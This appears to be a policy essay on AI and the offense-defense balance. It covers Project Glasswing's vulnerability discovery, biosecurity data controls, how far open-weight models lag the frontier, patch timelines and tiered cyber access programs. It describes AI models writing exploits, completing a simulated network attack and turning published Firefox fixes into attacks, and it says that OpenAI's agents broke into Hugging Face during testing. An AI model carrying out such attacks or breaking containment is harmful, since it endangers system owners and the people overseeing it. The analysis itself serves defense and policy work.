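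Companies could have produced a similar jump by publishing old reports all at once. Mosk tested this by measuring the time between reserving a flaw's identification number and publishing the flaw. A release of old reports should have raised the median, but for Glasswing firms it fell from 75 days to 22. He also repeated the analysis with a false launch date a year earlier and found no effect.

The size of the increase depends heavily on the comparison. Relative to the large firms outside China, it is only about 40 percent, with weaker statistical evidence, although that comparison covers just the first two months. The Chinese firms also lacked Claude Opus 4.6, a public Anthropic model released in February. Once Mosk allows for that, the increase he attributes to Mythos falls from about 120 percent to about 63 percent. Early access probably did lead to more discoveries, but the headline figure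 may exaggerate Mythos's contribution.

The record of who found the flaws supports the same conclusion. At the average Glasswing firm, the number of published flaws found by its own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. But reports from outsiders also tripled, mostly from people with no recorded discoveries in 2024, even though independent researchers had no access to Mythos. Better public models may have contributed, or the publicity may have attracted new people. Firms do not always credit their own staff, so the internal share could be larger than it looks.

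Established outside researchers were more likely to move elsewhere. Many earn bug bounties, which pay for each valid report, and they now had to compete with companies using a much better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had found at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there than expected, based on researchers without that focus, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were just as likely to remain active.

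This side effect is encouraging because it spread some of the benefit to companies without the model. But it was small, at about one fewer flaw in Glasswing code every two years per person among the 981 researchers who had done most of their work there. Part of the decline may also have continued a trend from 2025.

Mosk found no sign that the extra discoveries slowed repairs. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes outsiders' findings to software makers, he could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Groups that distribute versions of Linux also kept up, shipping fixes in a median of one day, even though their security teams had no access to Mythos. But these figures cover only flaws that companies had fixed and disclosed, and leave out a much larger backlog.

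### Whether attackers lost anything

Mosk concludes that frontier AI helped defenders "find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them." His main evidence is that attackers exploited a smaller share of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws after the launch:

| Outcome | Change relative to Chinese firms | Change relative to large firms outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% | No significant change |
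| Share exploited within three months | No significant change | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when disclosed (zero-days) | Down 0.8 points, from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% |
| Number exploited within three months | Not reported | No significant change |

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if AI prevents no attacks. Suppose a company discloses 100 flaws and attackers exploit two of them. The company then uses AI to find and disclose 200 more flaws that no attacker was using. The exploited share drops from 2 percent to 0.67 percent, but attackers are still exploiting the same two flaws.

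This is roughly what happened. The Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch, while their total disclosures rose by at least two thirds. Mosk calls this dilution, and adds that the share of zero-days will fall almost automatically when companies scan their code, because people often discover a zero-day by noticing an attack. His data show that the model found flaws attackers were not using, but they don't show that attackers would have found them later.

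The data do not show that Mythos failed to prevent attacks, either. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large improvement would be hard to see. The comparison of numbers also covers only flaws published through May, before the largest increase in disclosures. By a rough calculation from Mosk's estimate, the number of flaws attackers exploited within three months could have fallen by two thirds or risen by almost 40 percent. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed many of the exploits they used that spring and summer. If Mythos is taking useful flaws away from them, the number of zero-days should begin to fall later.

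There is better evidence that publishing so many flaws did not immediately backfire. Attackers can learn from a disclosure where to look, and attacks on a flaw can become far more common afterwards. A widely used scoring system rated the additional flaws about as likely to attract attacks as earlier ones. Security researchers and others also kept publishing exploit code. Relative to the large firms outside China, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose about as fast as the number of disclosures. Yet the number of flaws known to be exploited did not rise noticeably.

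Mosk thinks attackers may have limited capacity and choose the flaws that offer the best return. But a model that can write exploits and carry out attacks would expand that capacity, so the limit offers less reassurance. In one British government test, Mythos completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

Glasswing shows that defenders can find many more flaws when they have a better model than attackers do. It cannot show what happens when both sides have the same model, because attackers did not have Mythos during the study. In that case, Mosk expects the outcome to depend on the two sides' relative capabilities. He measured when software makers released fixes, not when customers installed them.

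### Why biology is different

Bengio and colleagues report that offense currently has the advantage in biology, but they cite only one study for this, a 2025 paper by RAND's Casey Aveggio and colleagues that *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes. That study describes asymmetries between attackers and defenders but does not measure how much AI has changed them. Mosk tried to measure this change for software.

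RAND (2024) describes one such asymmetry in biotechnology, where offense can cost less than defense. A Canadian laboratory rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, whereas a new vaccine can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who also sees an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology but says future technology could conceivably shift it toward defense.

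The evidence about AI itself is more recent and mostly indirect. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In a trial of practical tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon, people using a model without its usual safeguards did substantially better than people with only the internet. Earlier trials found little or no effect, but they were small, may have had unrepresentative participants, and used models that soon became outdated.

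National laws and weapons treaties limit how realistic a trial researchers can run and what they can publish, so they usually test harmless substitutes, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. These tests can show that a model helps a beginner in the laboratory, but they don't measure how much it helps people developing vaccines, treatments and detection systems. Both measurements are needed to tell how AI has changed the balance between attackers and defenders.

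Design and harm are still further apart in biology than in computing. An AI agent that finds a software flaw can write the exploit and run it from the same computer. Someone with a dangerous biological design needs a way to test and spread it, in addition to the materials, equipment and skill that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that the risk depends on the user's expertise, intent and access to laboratory tools as well as on the model.

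AI may reduce some of these barriers more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. A model is unlikely to teach someone the hand movements needed to use a pipette well, but it could more easily explain an undocumented adjustment to a procedure or supply knowledge normally spread across a team of specialists. Sandbrink suggests that Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist, who had relevant protocols but could not make them work, might have succeeded with an AI assistant. If robots take over more laboratory work, manual skill may matter less too. Chan and colleagues say automated laboratories can already carry out part of the design, build and test cycle.

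Physical work slows defenders down too, as the Bundibugyo vaccine trials showed. Attackers have laboratory work to do, but they do not need regulatory approval or a product that is safe for everyone.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, but their model of missile defense suggests why more investment on both sides might not eventually favor the defender. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, about 4 percent of the missiles get through. With ten times as many missiles and interceptors, the percentage stays the same, but ten times as many missiles reach the ship. A vaccine resembles an interceptor because it usually protects against one pathogen or a few related ones. Clean indoor air reduces the spread of many airborne pathogens at once. This makes threat-agnostic defenses a better investment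 than trying to build a separate defense against every possible pathogen.

### Trying to separate the dangerous part

Sandbrink distinguishes language models from biological design tools, a distinction that could make it possible to restrict the riskiest tools without restricting everything. Language models mainly widen access by helping less experienced people use existing knowledge. Biological design tools, trained on biological data, mainly increase the maximum possible harm, because they could help skilled people create something worse than any existing pathogen. Governments might therefore want refusals and user checks for language models and tighter control over the most powerful design tools.

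In 2023, Sandbrink already expected the two classes to converge, because a language model could operate a design tool for someone who did not know how, or become better at design than the specialized tools. By early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could operate some of these tools through ordinary conversation. The distinction is still useful for seeing where safeguards are missing. In one survey, only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Another found that 23 percent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that most of those were fully open source.

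*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) tries to create the separation earlier, in the training data, with five proposed Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest, BDL-0, covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. BDL-1 covers data from which a model could learn general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. BDL-2 and BDL-3 cover properties that matter for outbreaks in animals and for infections in humans. BDL-4 covers data about changes that make potentially pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity.

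There is some evidence that leaving out training data can remove an ability. ESM3, a protein model, performed noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when viral proteins were excluded from its training data. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes but not those of viruses that infect complex organisms, did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. There is no obvious equivalent for software, because a model can learn to find flaws from the same ordinary code it uses to learn programming.

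But some of the same researchers also reversed the exclusion by training Evo 2 further on sequences from human-infecting viruses. The model became better at modeling such viruses and at predicting variants of the COVID-19 virus that could escape immunity. If a model's parameters are public, anyone with the data and enough skill can attempt the same. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues want to control access to the most concerning new data instead of relying on each developer to leave it out.

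The strictest proposed controls would keep data in secure research environments. Scientists would send their programs in to run on the data, and only approved results could leave. For especially hazardous data, scientists could not take the trained model out either. Other proposed measures include logs of who used the data, limits on downloads, and fake records that reveal a thief when opened.

The data could also help attackers. A vaccine designer may need to know which mutations help a virus escape immunity, and an attacker could misuse the same information. The proposal therefore also depends on deciding who gets access. Its advantage over controlling a general model is that new measurements of how a virus behaves require laboratory work, which does not automatically get cheaper when computing does. This bottleneck could last longer than a lead in AI, unless someone steals the data.

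Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme may stop working if models can infer the restricted information from less sensitive data. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone, without the laboratory measurements that the highest levels are meant to protect. The proposal also focuses on new data, so data that is already public would remain available.

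Restrictions can also slow legitimate research. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND team recommends producing more data to help cure diseases while letting only legitimate scientists use the most easily misused datasets. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so the team worries more about open data and tools from universities. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on pathogens causing a serious outbreak, because rapid sharing can then save lives.

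Screening DNA orders restores some separation between defensive and harmful uses after the design stage, whatever model produced the design. Sandbrink wants governments to make screening mandatory, but warns that design tools may produce harmful sequences that do not resemble any known threat. Suppliers would then have to predict what a sequence does instead of only comparing it with a list. Using AI to improve screening software would also be relatively easy to separate from harmful uses, though a supplier would have to stop attackers from testing their designs against the software.

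### Whether testing creates the danger it looks for

After 2001, the United States gave more people access to anthrax so they could develop defenses against it. Testing AI models for dangerous abilities can involve a similar tradeoff. Sandbrink argues that testers should fine-tune models, connect them to other tools and try different ways of getting them to work, because criminals may do the same. A tester who does this well may create a more dangerous system than the developer intended to release.

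Tests of hacking ability could also help attackers. One academic benchmark uses 898 real vulnerabilities in programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel, and scores models on whether they can produce working exploits. Mythos succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. The results help governments and companies judge the risk, but someone could also use the automatically scored tasks to train a model to attack.

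The comparison with biodefense is weaker when a company tests a model it has already built. An anthrax laboratory has to obtain or grow the hazard, but a model's dangerous abilities exist whether or not anyone measures them. Leaving them unmeasured could lead the company to release the model without adequate safeguards. AI testers can also often use simulated networks or harmless laboratory tasks, while some biodefense research needs the real organism.

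The risk is greater when testers deliberately make a model more dangerous. A laboratory can discover that a vial is missing by counting its stock, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Testers can also fail to contain the system, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

These risks are a reason to run the most dangerous tests in fewer places, with isolated computers and strict limits on who can use the modified models. Governments could also require testers to register these models and delete them when the work is finished. Otherwise, governments could lose track of the models, as the United States lost track of its high-containment laboratories.

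## Can defenses be installed before attackers get the same capability?

Project Glasswing gave defenders a better model than attackers had, but such an advantage lasts only until a comparable model is available to everyone. Early access is therefore enough only if defenders can build, test and install a protection before the capability spreads from the frontier. By most recent measurements, a capability spreads in three to seven months. Defenses take anywhere from a few days for some software flaws to decades for some industrial equipment.

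### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the spread of AI capabilities through open-weight models, because once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can recall them or monitor their use. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched the best open-weight model's score on a combined index of AI tests. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

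Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the parameters on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so any figure depends partly on when it is measured. Raschka also counts only public models, and closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

The lag in hacking ability has been somewhat longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on the simulated attack. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models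 released between January and September 2025. In October, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, used a different measure and found a similar lag of six to seven months (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The gap has broadly held since then, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, five months before Kimi's parameters became public. Moonshot had tried to limit this ability by removing hacking data before it published the parameters, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

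Even if the lag stays constant, the models anyone can download keep getting more dangerous. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's previous model scored 32.2 percent in July on a UK-US test of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. That test differs from AISI's, so the results do not show exactly how much Moonshot improved. But defenders reassured by the July result had only a few months before Moonshot's next model caught up with the closed models of June.

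These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, and attacking a real target is more like taking a private test. Large open-weight models also need expensive hardware, although Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

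For Glasswing's launch partners, the head start was longer than the usual lag because Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as the preview, the partners had about seven months between the launch in April and the day anyone could download a comparable model. Smaller organizations had much less time. On October 6, Anthropic opened a program to hospitals and utilities of any size that gives them its Mythos and other models with fewer cyber safeguards, according to Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. A regional hospital that first became eligible that day had 29 days before Moonshot published Kimi's parameters. (It could still benefit earlier, if the companies that wrote its software had fixed flaws with Mythos.)

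### How quickly a capability gets cheaper

Someone with access to a model may still be unable to afford to run it for weeks, but this obstacle is shrinking too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They find that the price falls about 47 percent every quarter, or 13-fold a year. On a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for example, the price of scoring 75 percent fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

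Suppose an attack needs $100,000 worth of model use today. At the average rate of price decline, the same work would cost about $7,700 in a year and $590 in two. An attack that only a government or successful criminal gang would pay for becomes affordable to almost anyone. An attacker who downloads a model pays only for this use, not for training.

Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The price therefore drops fastest in the early months, when defenders most need attackers to be short of money. One possible reason is that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it.

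*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of between five- and tenfold a year, which would leave the same attack costing $10,000 to $20,000 after one year. Neither estimate measures the cost of attacks. An actual intrusion may involve failed attempts, rented servers and people whose wages do not fall with the price of computing.

The limited evidence on hacking also shows a large drop in cost. AISI compared two models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost 28 cents, or about 45 times less. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in the long simulated attack, so the saving applies more to individual steps than to a complete operation.

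### Whether the frontier is speeding up

The lag in months also does not show how much capabilities improve in that time. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Readers cannot check all of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

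In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of the changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. But in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

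These reports may all be accurate, since they cover different companies and measures. Work with a clear goal and an automatic test is also the easiest to hand over to AI. Epoch AI said in October that AI could "not yet" automate AI research as a whole.

If the frontier moves twice as fast while open-weight developers stay five months behind, defenders will have five months to prepare for progress that used to take ten months. But if open-weight developers can't keep up, the lag will grow and defenders will have more time.

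Chip controls could delay attackers' access to the same capability, because most of the leading open-weight models come from China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Huawei's Horinger data center, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting computing power abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant amounts of computing power to these companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

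The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That would probably lengthen the lag. But Amazon's Ergo limits how much controls on China can achieve, because it is an American model released about six months behind the frontier. As long as American developers keep releasing such models, controls on China alone might extend the general lag from three months to six, even if Chinese developers published nothing more.

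### How long defenses take

For zero-days, which attackers are already exploiting, Mosk cites research on how long repair takes. After someone detects the attack, the flaw stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34. The mean is so much higher because a minority of flaws stay open for a very long time. The defenses that supporters of differential development cite as precedents mostly took longer:

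| Defense | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Patch for a zero-day | Median of 9 days, mean of 34 |
| Bundibugyo vaccine | 197 days from the emergency declaration to an efficacy trial |
| First mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 | About 11 months from the genome to public use, after decades of research |
| Encrypted web connections | Almost 3 years to go from 58 to 81 percent of page loads |
| Memory-safe code in Android | 5 years to cut memory errors from 76 to 24 percent of vulnerabilities |
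| Quantum-resistant encryption | 8 years from NIST's call to the first standards |
| Research reactor conversion | Unfinished after 38 years, with 74 civilian reactors still using or planning to use highly enriched fuel |

Only the patches fit comfortably within a lag of three to seven months. The comparison is a little unfair to the slower defenses, since cryptographers and Rust's developers were not responding to an emergency. Even so, defenders would have to start most of this work long before a frontier model demonstrates the attack.

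Even a delay of a few weeks becomes riskier as attackers speed up. Suppose defenders have found a flaw that attackers have not, and attackers find any given flaw at a constant rate of *r* per year. If the repair takes *t* years, the chance that attackers find the flaw before it is repaired is 1 − e<sup>−rt</sup>. For a 34-day repair, that chance is about 0.9 percent at a rate of 0.1 a year, 9 percent at 1 a year, and 61 percent at 10 a year.

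At the lowest rate, a company with 1,000 such flaws could therefore expect attackers to find about nine of them before it repairs them. At the middle rate, it could expect them to find almost 90, and it would have to finish each repair in about three and a half days to bring the number back to nine. At these low rates, the expected number of flaws that attackers find is roughly proportional to the mean repair time, which the few very slow repairs raise considerably. A company that looks only at its median of nine days may therefore overlook most of its risk.

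The calculation assumes that attackers have to find the flaw on their own, but a published fix can reveal it. Firefox is open-source, and its developers publish fixes before the corrected version reaches users. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. In their controlled test, it produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 per release. Each attack required one click from the victim.

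At the average rate of price decline, the same attack would cost about $77 a year later. Browser developers can reduce this danger without new technology by shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it. A hospital whose medical devices run on open-source software has less control, because the fix becomes public long before the manufacturer has tested it on the device.

### When discovery outruns repair

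AI has made flaws much easier to find, so the bottleneck is now repair. Anthropic said Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. More than 33,000 of the verified flaws, including some from Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software, were rated critical or high, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Todd notes that fewer than half of those partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched. The survey therefore doesn't show how much safer the software has become.

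Anthropic's public ledger gives a clearer view of a smaller set of flaws. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted 26,153 findings that Anthropic had reported. Of these, 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 were marked fixed, which is 0.8 percent of all findings and 7 percent of those on the ledger. Neither percentage should be compared with the survey's 129,000 flaws, which are a separate dataset. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a later VulnCheck count of 217 marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers.

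This backlog is compatible with Mosk's finding that the extra discoveries did not slow repairs. His repair times cover only flaws that have been fixed, while the ledger also includes those still waiting, so they could hold steady even as the backlog grew.

Suppose a small software project can fix 20 flaws a month, and AI raises the number of reports from 20 to 200 a month. If the maintainers fix only the 20 most serious new reports each month, each completed repair can still take 30 days while the backlog grows by 180 flaws a month. The organizations also differ, since Glasswing's partners include some of the world's richest companies, while many open-source maintainers work in their spare time. Some of the 4,866 flaws may also be less urgent, or may have been fixed without anyone updating the ledger.

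So far, attackers have used few of the flaws that AI found. By September, they had exploited two of the 300 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing, one in a publishing system and one in a file server. VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026 found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws (1.3 percent), roughly the rate for vulnerabilities in general. This is only partly reassuring, because the same rate applied to a much larger number of flaws means more successful attacks.

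Attackers may not need new flaws yet. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) had seen no increase in zero-day use by September and guessed that flaws several years old were still "keeping attackers well fed". Software makers often fixed these flaws long ago, but many users never installed the fix. Until someone updates their machines, finding flaws faster does little to help either these users or their attackers.

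The most public test of an emergency repair came on October 21, when the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, released fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models and reported the flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, 2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would build an exploit before websites could update. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

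By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). This is a success for defenders, who used AI to find the flaws first and then released a fix within days of the leak becoming dangerous. But five days is a short period, and a careful intruder may stay undetected for months. The websites that temporarily limited access also show that defenders do not always have to finish a repair before attackers are ready, provided they can tolerate the reduced access while they work.

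Such emergencies take up staff as well as time, so a team that can handle one in a month may not be able to handle five. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes PHP2Shell as one of a series of critical disclosures that people began calling "Black October", and cites a Wall Street Journal report that responders were strained. He sees this strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to patch the internet. He also expects the rise in reported vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

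### What AI can speed up

AI can speed up the parts of a defense that consist of reading, writing and testing code. It can find a flaw, sort urgent reports from trivial ones, draft a patch and run the program thousands of times to see whether the patch breaks anything. Somebody still has to check the result. The Hacker News reports that AI-written patches can introduce new risks, and that roughly 44 percent of AI code-generation tasks introduced a security problem.

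How much AI shortens the delay depends on how much of it comes from preparing the patch. Suppose a water utility needs 10 days to prepare a patch and then waits 80 days for a planned shutdown to install it. If AI makes the preparation ten times faster, the total falls from 90 days to 81. A browser company with the same 10 days of preparation and one day of automatic updates would go from 11 days to two. AI therefore helps most where software was already easiest to defend, and organizations with old equipment fall further behind. The utility would probably benefit more from money for a spare control system, which would let engineers patch one system while the other runs, than from a better model.

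The spread of a capability also helps some defenders, because organizations without access to a frontier model can use open-weight ones. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. The article also reports that Cisco, the network equipment company, has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. A hospital could run such a model on its own computers without sending private data to anyone. But a critic of open release quoted in the article says that hospitals can't change tactics within a week, as a ransomware crew can.

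Defenses take much longer to install in biology than in cybersecurity, and there is no comparable measurement of the lag before attackers get the same capability. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. Some biological design tools may have no lag at all, because their developers publish them openly from the start, though laboratory work still slows both attackers and defenders.

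AI can help design a vaccine or analyze trial results, but it cannot make volunteers develop immunity faster, and an efficacy trial has to wait until enough people have been exposed to the disease. In the Bundibugyo outbreak, even instant manufacture would have removed only a small part of the 197 days before the efficacy trial. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that physical research will advance proportionally less than digital research by the end of the decade, although it adds that faster digital work will create strong incentives to remove the physical bottlenecks.

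Some of those bottlenecks are institutional, and governments can remove them in advance. They can agree on how laboratories will send samples across borders, approve the design of a trial before an outbreak, and pay a factory to keep a production line ready. Masks and air filters already exist, so the delay comes from procurement and installation. A government that orders them after a dangerous model appears will compete with every other buyer for the same factories' output, and it will probably have only a few months before people can download a similar model.

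## What changes when a few firms hold the frontier?

In the months before a new AI capability spreads, the company that built the model decides which defenders may use it. No company had that control over the older protective technologies. The US Department of Energy paid for the new reactor fuel, academics published the methods behind public-key encryption, and governments and foundations bought vaccines for people who could not afford them. Mozilla funded Rust, but anyone could download the language, including Mozilla's competitors.

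NIST's search for quantum-resistant encryption was especially open. The agency invited proposals from researchers anywhere, published them and asked everyone else to try to break them. In 2022, two researchers at a Belgian university broke a promising candidate called SIKE with an ordinary computer. NIST had not yet made SIKE a standard, so the failure did no harm.

When an AI company gives defenders restricted early access to a model, it makes most of the decisions itself. It chooses the defenders, sets the conditions of their access and judges how dangerous its own model is. It usually also sells them the model.

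### How defenders get access

Anthropic itself chose the first members of Project Glasswing. The project had 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and the company also gave its Mythos Preview model to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It promised up to $100 million in credits to pay for using the model and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. All the launch partners are headquartered in the United States, as Mosk points out, and other companies depend on much of the software they make.

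On June 2, eight weeks after launching Project Glasswing, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. It looked for organizations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The expansion brought in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and health care.

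Choosing defenders by how many people depend on their code makes sense, because a patch from one large software maker can protect thousands of organizations outside Glasswing. But outsiders cannot check how well Anthropic applied this rule. Anthropic declined to name the new members (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). A few have identified themselves, including the telecommunications company BT, the first British firm to join publicly (Hale, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*, 2026).

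In August, Anthropic began giving more customers the results of Claude Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user can prompt the model directly. Someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has far less chance to misuse the model. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code, and security companies started building it into their products. A hospital could eventually benefit through software it already used, without applying for access.

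On October 6, Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and announced that Glasswing's members would move into the highest. OpenAI had made a similar change in August to Daybreak, which it launched in June, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Responding to intrusions, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws |
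| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to intrusions, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations and individuals | Authorized research into flaws, testing exploits |

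The conditions in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* become stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, an organization must verify its identity, describe its security work and confirm that it uses basic protections such as multi-factor login. Red Team Access is for people who look for weaknesses by attacking systems with the owner's permission. An in-house team must show that its company takes security seriously, for example with a recognized certificate or a bug bounty program at least a year old, and the company must run background checks on its testers. Up to 75 people per organization can use this tier. Specialized Access is limited to 25 people per organization, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application.

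The access tiers differ greatly in what they let the model do. The Hacker News reports that in a test of 50 hacking tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 for an ordinary user, 46 for a user with Defense Access and none for a user with Red Team Access. OpenAI says its Red model completes 95 percent of a set of security requests, while a Blue user's model completes 2 percent. Most approved defenders can therefore use the model to read code and respond to intrusions, but can use very little of its ability to attack.

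### Who could not join

Companies in China and Russia could not join Glasswing at any stage. Anthropic did not offer its services in either country, and in September 2025 it had also barred companies with majority owners in unsupported regions, wherever they operated. Mosk compares this to an export control, except that a company imposed it.

The exclusion had a security rationale. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, so a Chinese Glasswing member might have had to pass its discoveries to a state that also conducts cyberattacks. But people worldwide use Lenovo laptops and Huawei network equipment. If those companies find fewer flaws in their products, some of the resulting break-ins will happen in countries that Anthropic wanted to protect.

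Independent researchers had to wait six months, but they can now apply for Defense Access, which has a two-day target for decisions. Anthropic does not let individuals apply for the tier that covers writing exploits. A small testing firm without the usual credentials can apply if it has been in business for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document its recent work. These are reasonable precautions against criminals posing as researchers, but they also favor people who already have an employer and a certificate. Useful security work does not always start that way; Rust, for example, began as one programmer's side project.

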